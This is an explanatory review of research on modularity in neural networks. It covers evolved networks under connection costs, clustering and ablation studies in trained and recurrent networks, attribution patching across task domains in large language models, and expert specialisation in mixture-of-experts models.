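In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that simulated networks evolve modules when their goals keep changing but share subgoals. In one problem from this line of research, a network receives eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns on each side count as objects. The goal alternates between detecting whether there is an object on both sides and detecting whether there is one on at least one side. Both goals require the network to recognise objects on each side, and differ only in how it combines the two answers. Under a constant goal, evolution produced networks that were not modular and adapted more slowly.

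A system with two weights helps to explain this. Suppose the output should always equal the first of two inputs, and the system computes it as a × (first input) + b × (second input). If both inputs are always 1, any weights that sum to 1 will work, including a = b = 0.5, which mixes the inputs. If the second input changes to −1, the weights must also satisfy a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 meet both conditions, so the unneeded connection disappears. Starting from a = b = 0.5, the smallest adjustment that meets the second condition gives exactly these weights. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) presented a full evolutionary model that can be solved exactly, which also suggests why changing goals can speed up evolution.

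It is unclear how many natural environments change in this way, or how often. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested an explanation that works in a constant environment: connections use resources, and networks that use fewer resources happen to be modular. They evolved networks on the eight-pixel problem for 25,000 generations with the goal fixed at "both sides". In 50 trials, selection favoured only correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured a low connection cost, measured as the summed squared length of all connections, although this second pressure applied only a quarter of the time.

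| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Best two-way split separates left and right inputs | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| Separate nodes solve the left and right subproblems perfectly | 0% of trials | 39% of trials |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

A Q of 0.42 is similar to the highest that Clune and colleagues obtained with changing goals and no connection cost. They also mapped which combinations of connection cost and modularity allow good performance. Networks that performed perfectly existed at every level of modularity, which explains why selection for performance alone does not favor modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were highly modular.

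Clune and colleagues then tested evolvability directly by switching networks that had mastered the "both sides" goal to "either side". Networks that had evolved with a connection cost took a median of 3 generations to adapt, and the others took 65. For the opposite switch, the medians were 12 and 222.5. This is good evidence that the networks evolved with a connection cost were easier to change, but clustering may not be the only reason. They also had fewer nodes and connections to adjust. In addition, the new goal used the same subproblems as the old one, and Clune and colleagues attribute the faster adaptation to the match between the modules and these subproblems. The modular networks might have had no advantage if the change had cut across the left and right halves.

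In the simulation, selection rewarded short wiring but never separate change, so the ability to change one part at a time was a by-product. Evolutionary psychologists propose a different order of events. According to *Allocating structure to function*, massive modularity holds that selection targets each module separately and that specialisation is the result.

The experiment also shows that clusters can form even when a task can't be divided into subtasks. Clune and colleagues gave other networks the task of reporting whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from all eight. A connection cost still made these networks more modular than those without one, though less modular than on the divisible task. Even on the divisible task, the best split failed to separate the left and right inputs in 44% of the trials with a connection cost. An investigator who saw only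 the wiring of one of these networks could find clear clusters and wrongly conclude that each had its own subtask.

### Clusters in trained networks

These networks were tiny, and evolution had shaped them. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues asked whether ordinary training also produces clusters. They treated each neuron as a node and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a connection, then searched for the division into groups with the lowest normalised cut. A lower value means the groups are better separated. To calculate it, they took the share of connection strength at each group's nodes that leaves the group, then added these shares together. In the two-triangle example, one of the seven connection ends in each triangle belongs to a connection that leaves it, so the normalised cut is 1/7 + 1/7, about 0.29.

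A low value alone is weak evidence of clustering, because training makes some weights much larger than others, and a few large weights can look like clusters wherever they are in the layer. So Filan and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which kept their sizes but destroyed their arrangement. Trained networks were typically more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more clusterable than their own shuffled versions. This means training tends to arrange weights in clusters, though not reliably.

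Hod, Filan and colleagues followed this up in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* by asking whether the clusters have specialised functions. They tested for two indirect signs of specialisation. A cluster is important if removing it harms the network's performance, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same features of the input. Even clusters derived from the weights alone contained groups of neurons that were important and coherent.

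Neither sign amounts to functional modularity. A cluster can be important because every task depends on it, and neurons outside a cluster can respond to the same feature as those inside it. Béna and Goodman instead conclude from this line of research that specialised function can emerge even without modular wiring. Both readings can be true, since clusters may be a better place to look for specialised groups than random sets of neurons even if many such groups lie outside any cluster.

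These studies examined networks with whatever wiring training produced, so they could not establish how much separation a function needs. That requires experiments that control the wiring.

### Two modules that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman gave each of two modules its own digit and chose a task that the modules could solve almost separately. The network has to output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if one is odd and the other even. Each module therefore needs to recognise its own digit and receive a single bit about the other one, whether it is odd or even. The modules are recurrent, meaning that their neurons feed back into one another over several time steps. Before the output, information can pass between the modules only through the connections that link them.

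With 25 neurons per module, 625 connections are possible in each direction. If a fraction p of them exists, the modularity score works out as

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways after training:

- For probing, they trained a new classifier to read each digit from the activity of one module.
- For ablation, they trained a single classifier to read the digits from both modules, silenced one module, and recorded the loss of accuracy on each digit.
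- For correlation, they checked whether a module's activity stayed more similar when its own digit was the same than when the other digit was.

They rescaled every result so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant a perfect link. Suppose chance is 10%, and a probe reads a module's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 55%. The rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and the module's specialisation is the difference, 0.4. If the other module also scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.5 on the other, the network's specialisation is 0.4 too. It would be 1 if each module held perfect information about its own digit and none about the other.

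On all three measures, specialisation rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum of 0.5. The formula for Q partly explains this. At Q = 0.4, p is 1/9, so about 69 connections still run in each direction, far more than one bit requires. At Q = 0.49 about six remain, and at Q = 0.498 only one. The top fifth of the scale thus covers a nearly 70-fold reduction in connections. The relationship was clearer when Béna and Goodman plotted specialisation against p on a logarithmic scale. Q is therefore a poor guide in the range where specialisation changes most, and counting the connections between two parts is a better way to tell whether they are separate.

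Wiring was only one of several influences on specialisation. Specialisation weakened when the two digits were often the same, because each module could then guess the other's digit from its own, and strengthened when the modules received letters from two different sets. Limited resources also encouraged it. When both modules saw both images, they specialised only when they were too small for either to recognise both digits alone. Forcing their output through a layer of five neurons also strengthened specialisation.

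In one design, the more confident module determined the answer. Often a single module made the decisions and learned both digits, so the network scored low on specialisation. Béna and Goodman concede that dividing the work into deciding and providing context is arguably a form of specialisation too. Their measures can't detect it because they cover only a division by digit.

Specialisation also changed while the network was running. When the modules had many connections between them, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate. It then stayed level if the image was constant, but kept falling if the image was noisy, because each time step brought new information for the modules to share. As with the heat in Simon's building, the result depends on when it is measured, since a module that is specialised at the first time step can hold information about both digits by the last.

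*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* mathematically analyses the learning dynamics of simplified linear modules and also finds that a modular architecture doesn't guarantee specialised modules. This agreement makes it less likely that Béna and Goodman's result is peculiar to handwritten digits. They measured only the two modules they had defined in advance, however, so they could have missed a specialised group of neurons spread across both.

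The ablation measure comes closest to testing independent disruptability, although it uses a newly trained classifier instead of the network's own output. Probing is closer to a test of encapsulation, since it detects whether a module contains information about the other digit, but a probe can also find information that the module never uses. None of the measures tests independent evolvability. Such a test would require training a network further on one digit and checking whether its recognition of the other changed.

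### What an interpreter can read from the wiring

Missing connections are the most reliable evidence in a wiring map. If no path leads from one part of a network to another, the first cannot influence the second during use, whatever the input. Weak or sparse connections do not rule out influence, because a single connection can carry one bit, and in the digit task one bit was enough to decide which answer was correct.

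The size of a weight can also mislead, because a connection's effect is the weight multiplied by the activity of the neuron that sends the signal. A weight of 10 from a neuron whose activity never exceeds 0.01 contributes at most 0.1, while a weight of 0.5 from a neuron whose activity is 4 contributes 2. A map of the weights alone would show the first connection as 20 times stronger. A related problem is that some connections between features are irrelevant to the model's behaviour, as Anthropic's work on interference weights describes.

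Even mapping the connections in a transformer is difficult, because all sublayers share the residual stream. A diagram of direct connections links each sublayer to every later one, even when the two use separate subspaces and never interact. An informative map has to record how strongly the directions one part writes to overlap with the directions another part reads from. Clusters in such a map would be groups of subspaces, which might not correspond to groups of neurons.

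A cluster is still a useful place to start, because it reduces the number of groups a researcher has to test. Developers can also penalise long or numerous connections during training to make a network easier to read, which can make clusters more common. According to Salatiello, networks with a bias towards short connections have shown more resistance to catastrophic forgetting, which is some evidence that clustering and independent change go together.

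To test whether a cluster can change independently, a researcher could train only its weights on task A until performance improves by a fixed amount, then measure the change in performance on task B. The researcher could then repeat this with random sets of the same number of weights. If performance on B drops as much after training the cluster as after training a random set, the cluster does not protect against interference, even if its wiring is clearly clustered.

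## Modular function in networks not designed for it

Researchers can look for modules by finding clusters in a network's wiring and then working out what they do, or by choosing a function, such as addition, and looking for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) took the second approach in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, studying ordinary networks with no built-in modules. They define a module as a subset of weights responsible for a chosen function. They use weights instead of neurons because signals for two functions can pass through the same neuron even when different weights compute each function.

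### Masks that isolate a function

The method looks for a small part of a trained network that can still perform the function:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a probability of staying in the network, initially 0.9.
3. Draw random masks from these probabilities. A mask multiplies each weight by 1 or 0, so it can remove a weight but can't rescale it.
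4. Adjust the probabilities so that the masked network performs the function well, with a penalty that lowers the probability of any weight the function doesn't need.
5. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5.

The weights that the mask keeps are enough to perform the function. Csordás and colleagues also invert the mask, removing these weights and keeping all the others, to test whether the network can still perform other functions without them.

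Csordás and colleagues looked for two properties. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses weights if it applies the same ones whenever it needs the same function. One measure of sharing divides the number of weights that two functions have in common by the number that at least one of them uses. Another divides it by the number used by whichever function uses fewer. If addition uses 100 weights and multiplication uses the same 100 plus 280 others, the first measure is only 0.26, but the second is 1. In a network that could add or multiply, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which partly explains a low score on the first measure. The researchers therefore relied mainly on how much accuracy fell when they removed weights.

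That network specialised to some extent. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. To test reuse, they trained another network to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. One adder could have served both sums, but the network learned addition twice:

| Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
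| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% |

This is a double dissociation between two instances of the same function. Changes to the weights can disrupt either sum without disrupting the other, but the network fails the test of one-to-one mapping because two structures carry out addition. A psychologist who saw only the accuracies might wrongly infer that the two sums require different operations.

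Other experiments also found little reuse. When a network learned a series of image tasks that differed only in the order of the pixels, later tasks shared few weights with earlier ones until the network ran out of free weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle. To reuse an adder, a network has to deliver both pairs of numbers to it in the same format, which is difficult because ordinary weights have to move and transform data at the same time.

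A mask can be misleading because it is itself trained. It shows that some weights are enough for addition, but the complete network may add differently. The inverted masks are better evidence. The mask that removes the weights for a + b was not trained to preserve c + d, so the 94% accuracy is not a result of the search.

### Localisers borrowed from brain imaging

Research on large language models has mostly looked for specialised neurons. Neuroscientists find the language areas of the brain by comparing its activity when people read sentences with its activity when they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this comparison, called a localiser, to language models. Ablating the units that distinguished most strongly between sentences and made-up words impaired the models' performance on language tasks. Ablating units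 selected by localisers for mathematical reasoning and theory of mind (reasoning about what others think and feel) impaired performance on the matching benchmark in some models but not in others.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) offer another explanation for the language result. Setting units to zero can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. If the localiser happened to select units with extreme values, removing them could harm the model whatever their function.

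A localiser selects units by how they respond, which may not match how much the model depends on them. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on the 1% of units that responded most to each of many grammatical phenomena. Ablating these units lowered accuracy by 20.9% in a Gemma model and 12.7% in a Mistral model, the largest effects found. But the phenomena that most consistently engaged the same units were not the ones on which accuracy fell most when those units were ablated.

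How neurons are ranked also affects which functions appear separable. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that in all 17 models tested, ablating the neurons that mattered most for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English, but ablating those that mattered most for English did not reliably hurt English more. Ranking the neurons differently reversed this asymmetry. The sum of the two selective effects was positive in every model, but a sum can be positive when only one lesion is selective. For example, if the Chinese lesion hurts Chinese by 3 units more than English, and the English lesion hurts English by 1 unit less than Chinese, the sum is 2 even though there is no double dissociation.

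Some targeted lesions spare other abilities. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that ablating theory-of-mind units in 20 models caused no credible drop on general linguistic benchmarks, though this is only mild evidence of selectivity.

### Attribution patching on 46 tasks

Han and colleagues conducted the broadest test of this kind. They studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from four model families. Their 46 tasks cover four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain:

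- The 8 language tasks cover grammar, word forms and word categories.
- The 20 formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and computer code.
- The 9 physical tasks include predicting whether an object will float or sink.
- The 9 social tasks include inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

They selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, using a method called attribution patching:

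1. Write two prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activation of every feed-forward neuron at the last token.
3. Calculate each neuron's gradient, which is how much the model's preference for the right answer would change per unit of change in the neuron's activation.
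4. Multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient: attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × gradient.
5. Add up the neuron's scores over all the pairs in the task.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the original prompt and 1 on the alternative, with a gradient of 0.2. Its score is 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, which estimates how much the preference for the right answer would fall if the neuron took its value from the alternative prompt. A neuron with activations of 9 and 0 scores zero if its gradient is zero, because the difference in activation does not influence the answer. The method scores all the neurons at once, which takes much less computation than replacing their values one at a time. But it assumes that the preference changes linearly with the activation, so Han and colleagues also performed ablations.

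For each task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task has 2,000 top neurons, these figures correspond to about 457 and 117 shared neurons. Two random sets of that size, drawn from 2 million neurons, would share about 2, so even tasks in different domains share many more neurons than chance would produce.

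A clustering algorithm that used only the overlaps sorted the tasks into nearly the same four domains. Its agreement score was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Many language neurons were in early layers, but otherwise the domains used the same layers, so the separation is between neurons rather than layers.

### What the lesions impaired

For the ablations, Han and colleagues tested the model on one task while replacing the activations of another task's top neurons with their values on the tested task's alternative prompt. The average drops in accuracy were 25.9 percentage points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains, but the results varied considerably by domain:

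| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 25.9-point average mainly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain task pairs. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the drops within and outside the domain was not statistically significant. The evidence that a domain can be disrupted independently of the others is therefore strong for language and formal reasoning, fairly good for physical reasoning and weak for social reasoning.

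In one demonstration, a model was asked how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. With the language neurons ablated, the model still gave the right physical explanation but made grammatical errors. With the physical neurons ablated, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This required a much larger lesion, setting the top 5% of neurons to zero.

Han and colleagues conclude that the models have developed the same modular organisation as the human brain. They suggest that separate neurons keep different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another, during both training and use. The comparison with the brain is less direct than the comparison between tasks, because many of these tasks have not been tested with brain imaging, and they assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what is known about each network.

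### Vocabulary, prompt pairs and the top 0.1%

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so shared neurons might reflect a shared topic instead of a shared kind of reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four different measures of wording or meaning. The best of these groupings had an agreement score of 0.39 with the four domains, half the score for grouping by neuron overlap. Being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for each measure, but the coefficient for domain was only 0.14 with the measure based on whole sentences, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. Similarity of meaning therefore probably explains part of the pattern.

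They also ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters. It answered both prompts in a pair correctly 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% on formal tasks, 5% on physical ones and 9% on social ones. Chance is 25%, and GPT-2 scored below it in those three domains because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts. Its tasks overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, but this ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. The task design therefore doesn't produce the four domains in every model.

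The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence on whether *reasoning* produces the domains. GPT-2 is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six main models, and attribution patching has little to measure when a model ignores the difference between two prompts. A better comparison would be a model that understood the prompts well but couldn't solve the problems, though one may be hard to find.

The prompt pairs also create a blind spot that the GPT-2 comparison doesn't address. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, no matter how much the answer depends on it. For example, a neuron that recognises subtraction may be equally active for "132 − 129" and "130 − 129". The main ablations have the same blind spot, since replacing an activation with an identical value changes nothing. The four domains could therefore share a great deal of machinery that this method can't detect.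 The results apply to the neurons that carry the detail that the answer depends on.

Among the neurons the method detects, separation is sharpest for the most influential and weakens as more are included. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 2.6%. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, ablating the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43 points within the domain and 17 points outside it.

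The choice of ablation also affects the size of the damage. Substituting values from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and in Qwen2.5-32B this caused drops of 6 to 33 points within domains. When Han and colleagues used average values or zeros instead, the drops were only 1.5 to 8.5 points, although they were still larger than the drops in other domains. The model could thus answer most questions without useful signals from a domain's top neurons, either because other neurons carried the same information or because later layers compensated.

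### Shared motifs in recurrent networks

Smaller networks make it easier to study how tasks share neurons. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 20 related tasks from cognitive psychology. The network developed clusters of neurons, and silencing a cluster impaired the tasks that shared a particular computation but not others. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) investigated why silencing a cluster had such selective effects.

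Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks. In one, the network receives a direction, stores it and then points that way. In another, it has to point the opposite way. The networks used the same ring of stable activity patterns for both tasks, with each position representing one stored direction. The researchers call such a recurring pattern of activity a dynamical motif. Silencing one cluster of neurons disrupted the motif for delayed responses, and performance fell only on tasks that required a delayed response.

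The networks shared motifs between tasks even when they were nearly ten times larger, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing. By contrast, the networks of Csordás and colleagues learned addition twice. The results probably differ because the 15 tasks shared inputs and outputs, whereas the two additions had separate ones. Csordás and colleagues found that shared inputs and outputs affected the sharing of weights more than the similarity of the functions did.

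Whether the clusters were visible in single neurons depended on the activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its summed input. Clear clusters appeared with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive, but not with tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues therefore suggested that methods for studying whole patterns of activity might suit tanh networks better.

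Driscoll and colleagues attribute the difference to the need to keep motifs from interfering with each other, which favours activity patterns at right angles. Two patterns without negative values can be at right angles only if no neuron is active in both. If negative values are allowed, patterns can share neurons and still be at right angles, as with (1, 1) and (1, −1). Tanh activations can be negative, so tanh networks can have separate motifs without separate neurons, and Driscoll and colleagues found evidence that they do.

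### Permutations, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues tested this idea by ablating subspaces. They compare three kinds of coordinate change for separating two functions, each more flexible than the last:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it can separate two functions only if they use different neurons.
- A rotation can also separate functions that use the same neurons, provided that their subspaces are at right angles.
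- A bounded linear map can also stretch and shear the space, so the subspaces can meet at other angles. The bound limits how much more it can stretch one direction than another.

A general linear map can separate variables that a rotation cannot. Suppose two neurons output A + B and B, and later layers recover A by subtracting the second output from the first. If A is 3 and B is 2, the activation vector is (5, 2). Changing A moves this vector along (1, 0), and changing B moves it along (1, 1). These directions are not at right angles, so no rotation can give each variable its own axis. The linear map (x, y) → (x − y, y) gives (3, 2), whose coordinates are A and B. Setting the first coordinate to zero and reversing the map gives (2, 2), from which later layers compute A as 0 and B as 2.

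To score a separation, Saha and colleagues use a double dissociation index:

index = max(0, smaller target drop − larger collateral drop).

A target drop is the loss of accuracy on the task that a lesion should impair, and a collateral drop is the loss on the other task. One of their networks receives what amounts to a display of moving coloured dots and has to report either the motion or the colour. Its accuracy was about 87% on both tasks. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 51% on motion and 84% on colour, while ablating the colour subspace lowered it to 85% on motion and 56% on colour. The target drops are about 36 and 31 points, and the larger collateral drop is just under 4 points, which gives an index of about 0.28. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so even a lesion that completely removed the ability to do one task and spared the other would normally score only about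 0.37.

In the networks trained on 11 tasks, the most informative comparison was between two unrelated tasks: pointing away from a stimulus and deciding which of two stimuli was stronger.

| How the two functions were separated | Index in softplus network | Index in tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons assigned by task preference | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

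A search for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh network's score only to 0.08. It was therefore possible to disrupt each task independently by targeting subspaces, but barely possible by targeting neurons, as Driscoll and colleagues had proposed. In the softplus network, the linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation. Since every rotation is also an allowed linear map, the search must have missed the best linear map. A low score can therefore result from a failed search even when the network has separable subspaces.

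### Whether the search could create the separation

The learned maps might be so flexible that a search could separate almost any two tasks. A map for a network with 256 neurons contains 65,536 numbers, and Saha and colleagues trained it to make each subspace sufficient for one task. They also kept the version of the map with the largest selective drops on a preliminary measure.

Several controls make this unlikely. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps averaged an index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The search also failed on pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The index for these pairs never exceeded about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings. The final ablations used new trials, so the maps could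 not have succeeded by memorising the training data.

Ablating the block of coordinates left over for everything else lowered accuracy from 87% to about 72% on both motion and colour, so the separation is incomplete. Each task can be impaired without much harm to the other, but both also depend on something they share. This satisfies independent disruptability to a considerable degree, but not one-to-one mapping.

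### Separation measured by retrieval

Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. Their abstract describes these as dissociations under ablation, but their evaluation relied on nearest-neighbour retrieval. For example, they found the 99 pictures closest to a given picture in each subspace. In Swin-Base, the style subspace yielded 16 times as many pictures in the same style as the content subspace did. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and only 1.1 after a permutation.

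For language, they checked whether each subspace retrieved sentences with the same grammatical structure or the same meaning. In GPT-2 XL, permutations gave the syntax subspace no advantage over the meaning subspace at finding sentences with the same structure. Linear maps gave it a relative advantage of 0.95, where 1 would mean that only the syntax subspace found them. The meaning subspace's advantage at finding sentences with the same meaning likewise rose from 0 to 0.79. Some results were weaker; ResNet image models, for example, showed little separation of style under any of the maps.

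Controls with random labels and overlapping categories suggest that these distinctions are not artefacts of the maps either. But retrieval, like probing, can detect information that the model doesn't use. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a single direction explained 77% of the variance in motion strength, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests on image and language models as a next step. For now, the study's evidence for functional modularity comes from the recurrent networks.

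### Why the two studies differ about neurons

Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for different domains, while Saha and colleagues found that neurons could not separate syntax from meaning. These results are compatible partly because the two papers use "neuron" for different things. Han and colleagues examined the hidden neurons inside feed-forward sublayers. Saha and colleagues examined the vector that leaves a model's second-to-last layer. In a transformer, this vector belongs to the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special meaning, so the failure of permutations there is weak evidence about the neurons inside a feed-forward sublayer.

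The studies also compare different functions. Syntax and word meaning both belong to Han and colleagues' language domain, where tasks share many of their top neurons. Having separate neurons for grammar and arithmetic is consistent with having overlapping neurons for grammar and meaning. Network size may matter too, since the tanh networks had 256 neurons for 11 tasks, whereas the smallest model Han and colleagues studied has 1.3 million feed-forward neurons.

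A ratio of drops and the double dissociation index can give different impressions of the same lesions. If the average collateral drops found by Han and colleagues held for each pair of domains, the index for language and formal reasoning would be 0.204 − 0.030, or about 0.17. For physical and social reasoning it would be 0.079 − 0.041, or about 0.04, even though each lesion did about four times as much harm within its own domain as outside it. But these lesions covered only 0.1% of the neurons, and the index can't be high when the target drops are small. A low index can therefore result from either a small lesion or shared neurons.

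## What the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise in

A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into parts, called experts, whereas in an ordinary network researchers have to search for groups of neurons or directions that might be modules. The name suggests that each expert handles a subject, such as law or chemistry.

### From vowels to tokens

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) tried to stop subtasks from interfering with each other by giving each expert its own weights and training a gating network, the forerunner of the router, to decide which expert should handle each case. On a task with four vowels that form two easily confused pairs, the experts divided the work by pair, though not always with one expert per pair. In one run with eight experts, one learned to distinguish the vowels in one pair, two shared the other pair, and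 the remaining five did almost nothing. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found that the way experts divide a task depends strongly on what information the gating network receives. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) applied a sparse version to language modelling and translation, with a router that chooses experts for each token instead of each document. A legal contract and a chemistry textbook share many tokens, including commas, numbers and words like "the", so there was never a strong reason to expect one expert for law and another for chemistry.

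### Four answers

Researchers disagree about what the experts in current language models specialise in:

- *Broad domains.* Several developers, including those of OLMoE, report that texts on different subjects activate noticeably different experts.
- *Types of token.* The developers of Mixtral and OpenMoE found that routing depends more on syntax or on the token itself than on the topic.
- *Fine-grained operations.* *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts perform narrow tasks, often within one domain.
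- *Unrelated bundles of features.* Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert handles a collection of things with little in common.

The Mixtral developers tested whether experts specialise by topic, using the Pile, a collection of texts with labelled sources such as research papers and computer code. They saw no obvious pattern in which experts handled which topics. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suspect that Mixtral is a special case because of "sparse upcycling", which means building the experts from copies of a dense network's layers.

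However, Lasy and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. They measured each expert's preference for a source as

preference = (source's share of the expert's tokens) / (source's share of all tokens).

If code makes up 10% of all tokens but 30% of an expert's tokens, that expert's preference for code is 3. Most preferences were close to 1, although a few experts strongly favoured code or research papers. If each source had its own experts, most preferences would be near 0 and a few would be very high. The results are therefore good evidence against experts that specialise in whole sources, but weaker evidence against experts that specialise in subjects, because one subject can appear in several sources.

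### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that serve every subject. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. For each layer of a model, they followed these steps:

1. Record the weight that the router gives to every expert at the last token of each question.
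2. Average the weights over the questions in each domain, and rank the experts.
3. Keep the experts that rank in the top k in more than 80% of the domains.
4. From these, select the experts with the best trade-offs between a high average rank and a stable one.

They call the resulting group a standing committee, and found one in every layer of three models:

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Experts per token (k) | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight |
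|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% |

In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a committee of four experts received 70.5% of the weight, and the other 60 experts shared the remaining 29.5%. On average, a committee member received about 36 times as much weight as a non-member. The model also has two shared experts that process every token. These are meant to handle the common work so that the routed experts can specialise, but a committee still formed among the routed experts.

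The committees took more than half of the routing weight in only 10 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 26 layers, 5 of Qwen3's 48 and none of OLMoE's, although Wang, Xu and colleagues describe them as taking the majority. The evidence that domains share experts is more consistent. On average, two domains had about 87% of their top experts in common, measured as the number of experts in both top-k sets divided by the number in at least one.

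The choice of the last token could explain much of this. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way, for example with "Answer:", and a router that responds to the token itself would pick the same experts whatever the subject. This would also explain how a few experts can dominate even though developers train routers to spread tokens evenly, because a balanced router could still favour four experts at the end of a prompt if it favoured others elsewhere.

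To check that the committees were not peculiar to MMLU, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages. They again found committees of one to four experts, with 12% to 66% of the weight. But only 8 of the 28 committee members in the 14 layers they report belonged to the same layer's committee on MMLU. Chance would produce about one, but an overlap of 8 still suggests that the committee depends considerably on the kind of text, even if it does not depend on the exam subject.

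Words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" kept going to the same committee members, while technical terms were spread over many experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues infer that the committee handles grammar and the framing of a problem, and that other experts supply specialised knowledge. The observation fits at least as well with the view that experts specialise in types of token. Suppressing a committee also made DeepSeek-V2-Lite much worse at the exam, but this doesn't show that the committee has a special function, because the effect wasn't compared with that of suppressing other heavily used experts.

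### Why similar tokens go to similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer an explanation of why texts from one domain tend to share experts. A router is a linear map, so an expert's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and the router's weights for one expert are (2, −1):

| Token's vector | Calculation | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|
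| (3, 1) | 2 × 3 − 1 | 5 |
| (3.1, 1.1) | 2 × 3.1 − 1.1 | 5.1 |
| (5, 5) | 2 × 5 − 5 | 5 |

The first two vectors are close together, so their scores must be close. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that the scores of any two tokens differ by at most the distance between their vectors times a number, plus a remainder that is usually small. The number measures how strongly the router responds to the main directions in which the vectors vary, and the remainder covers the other directions.

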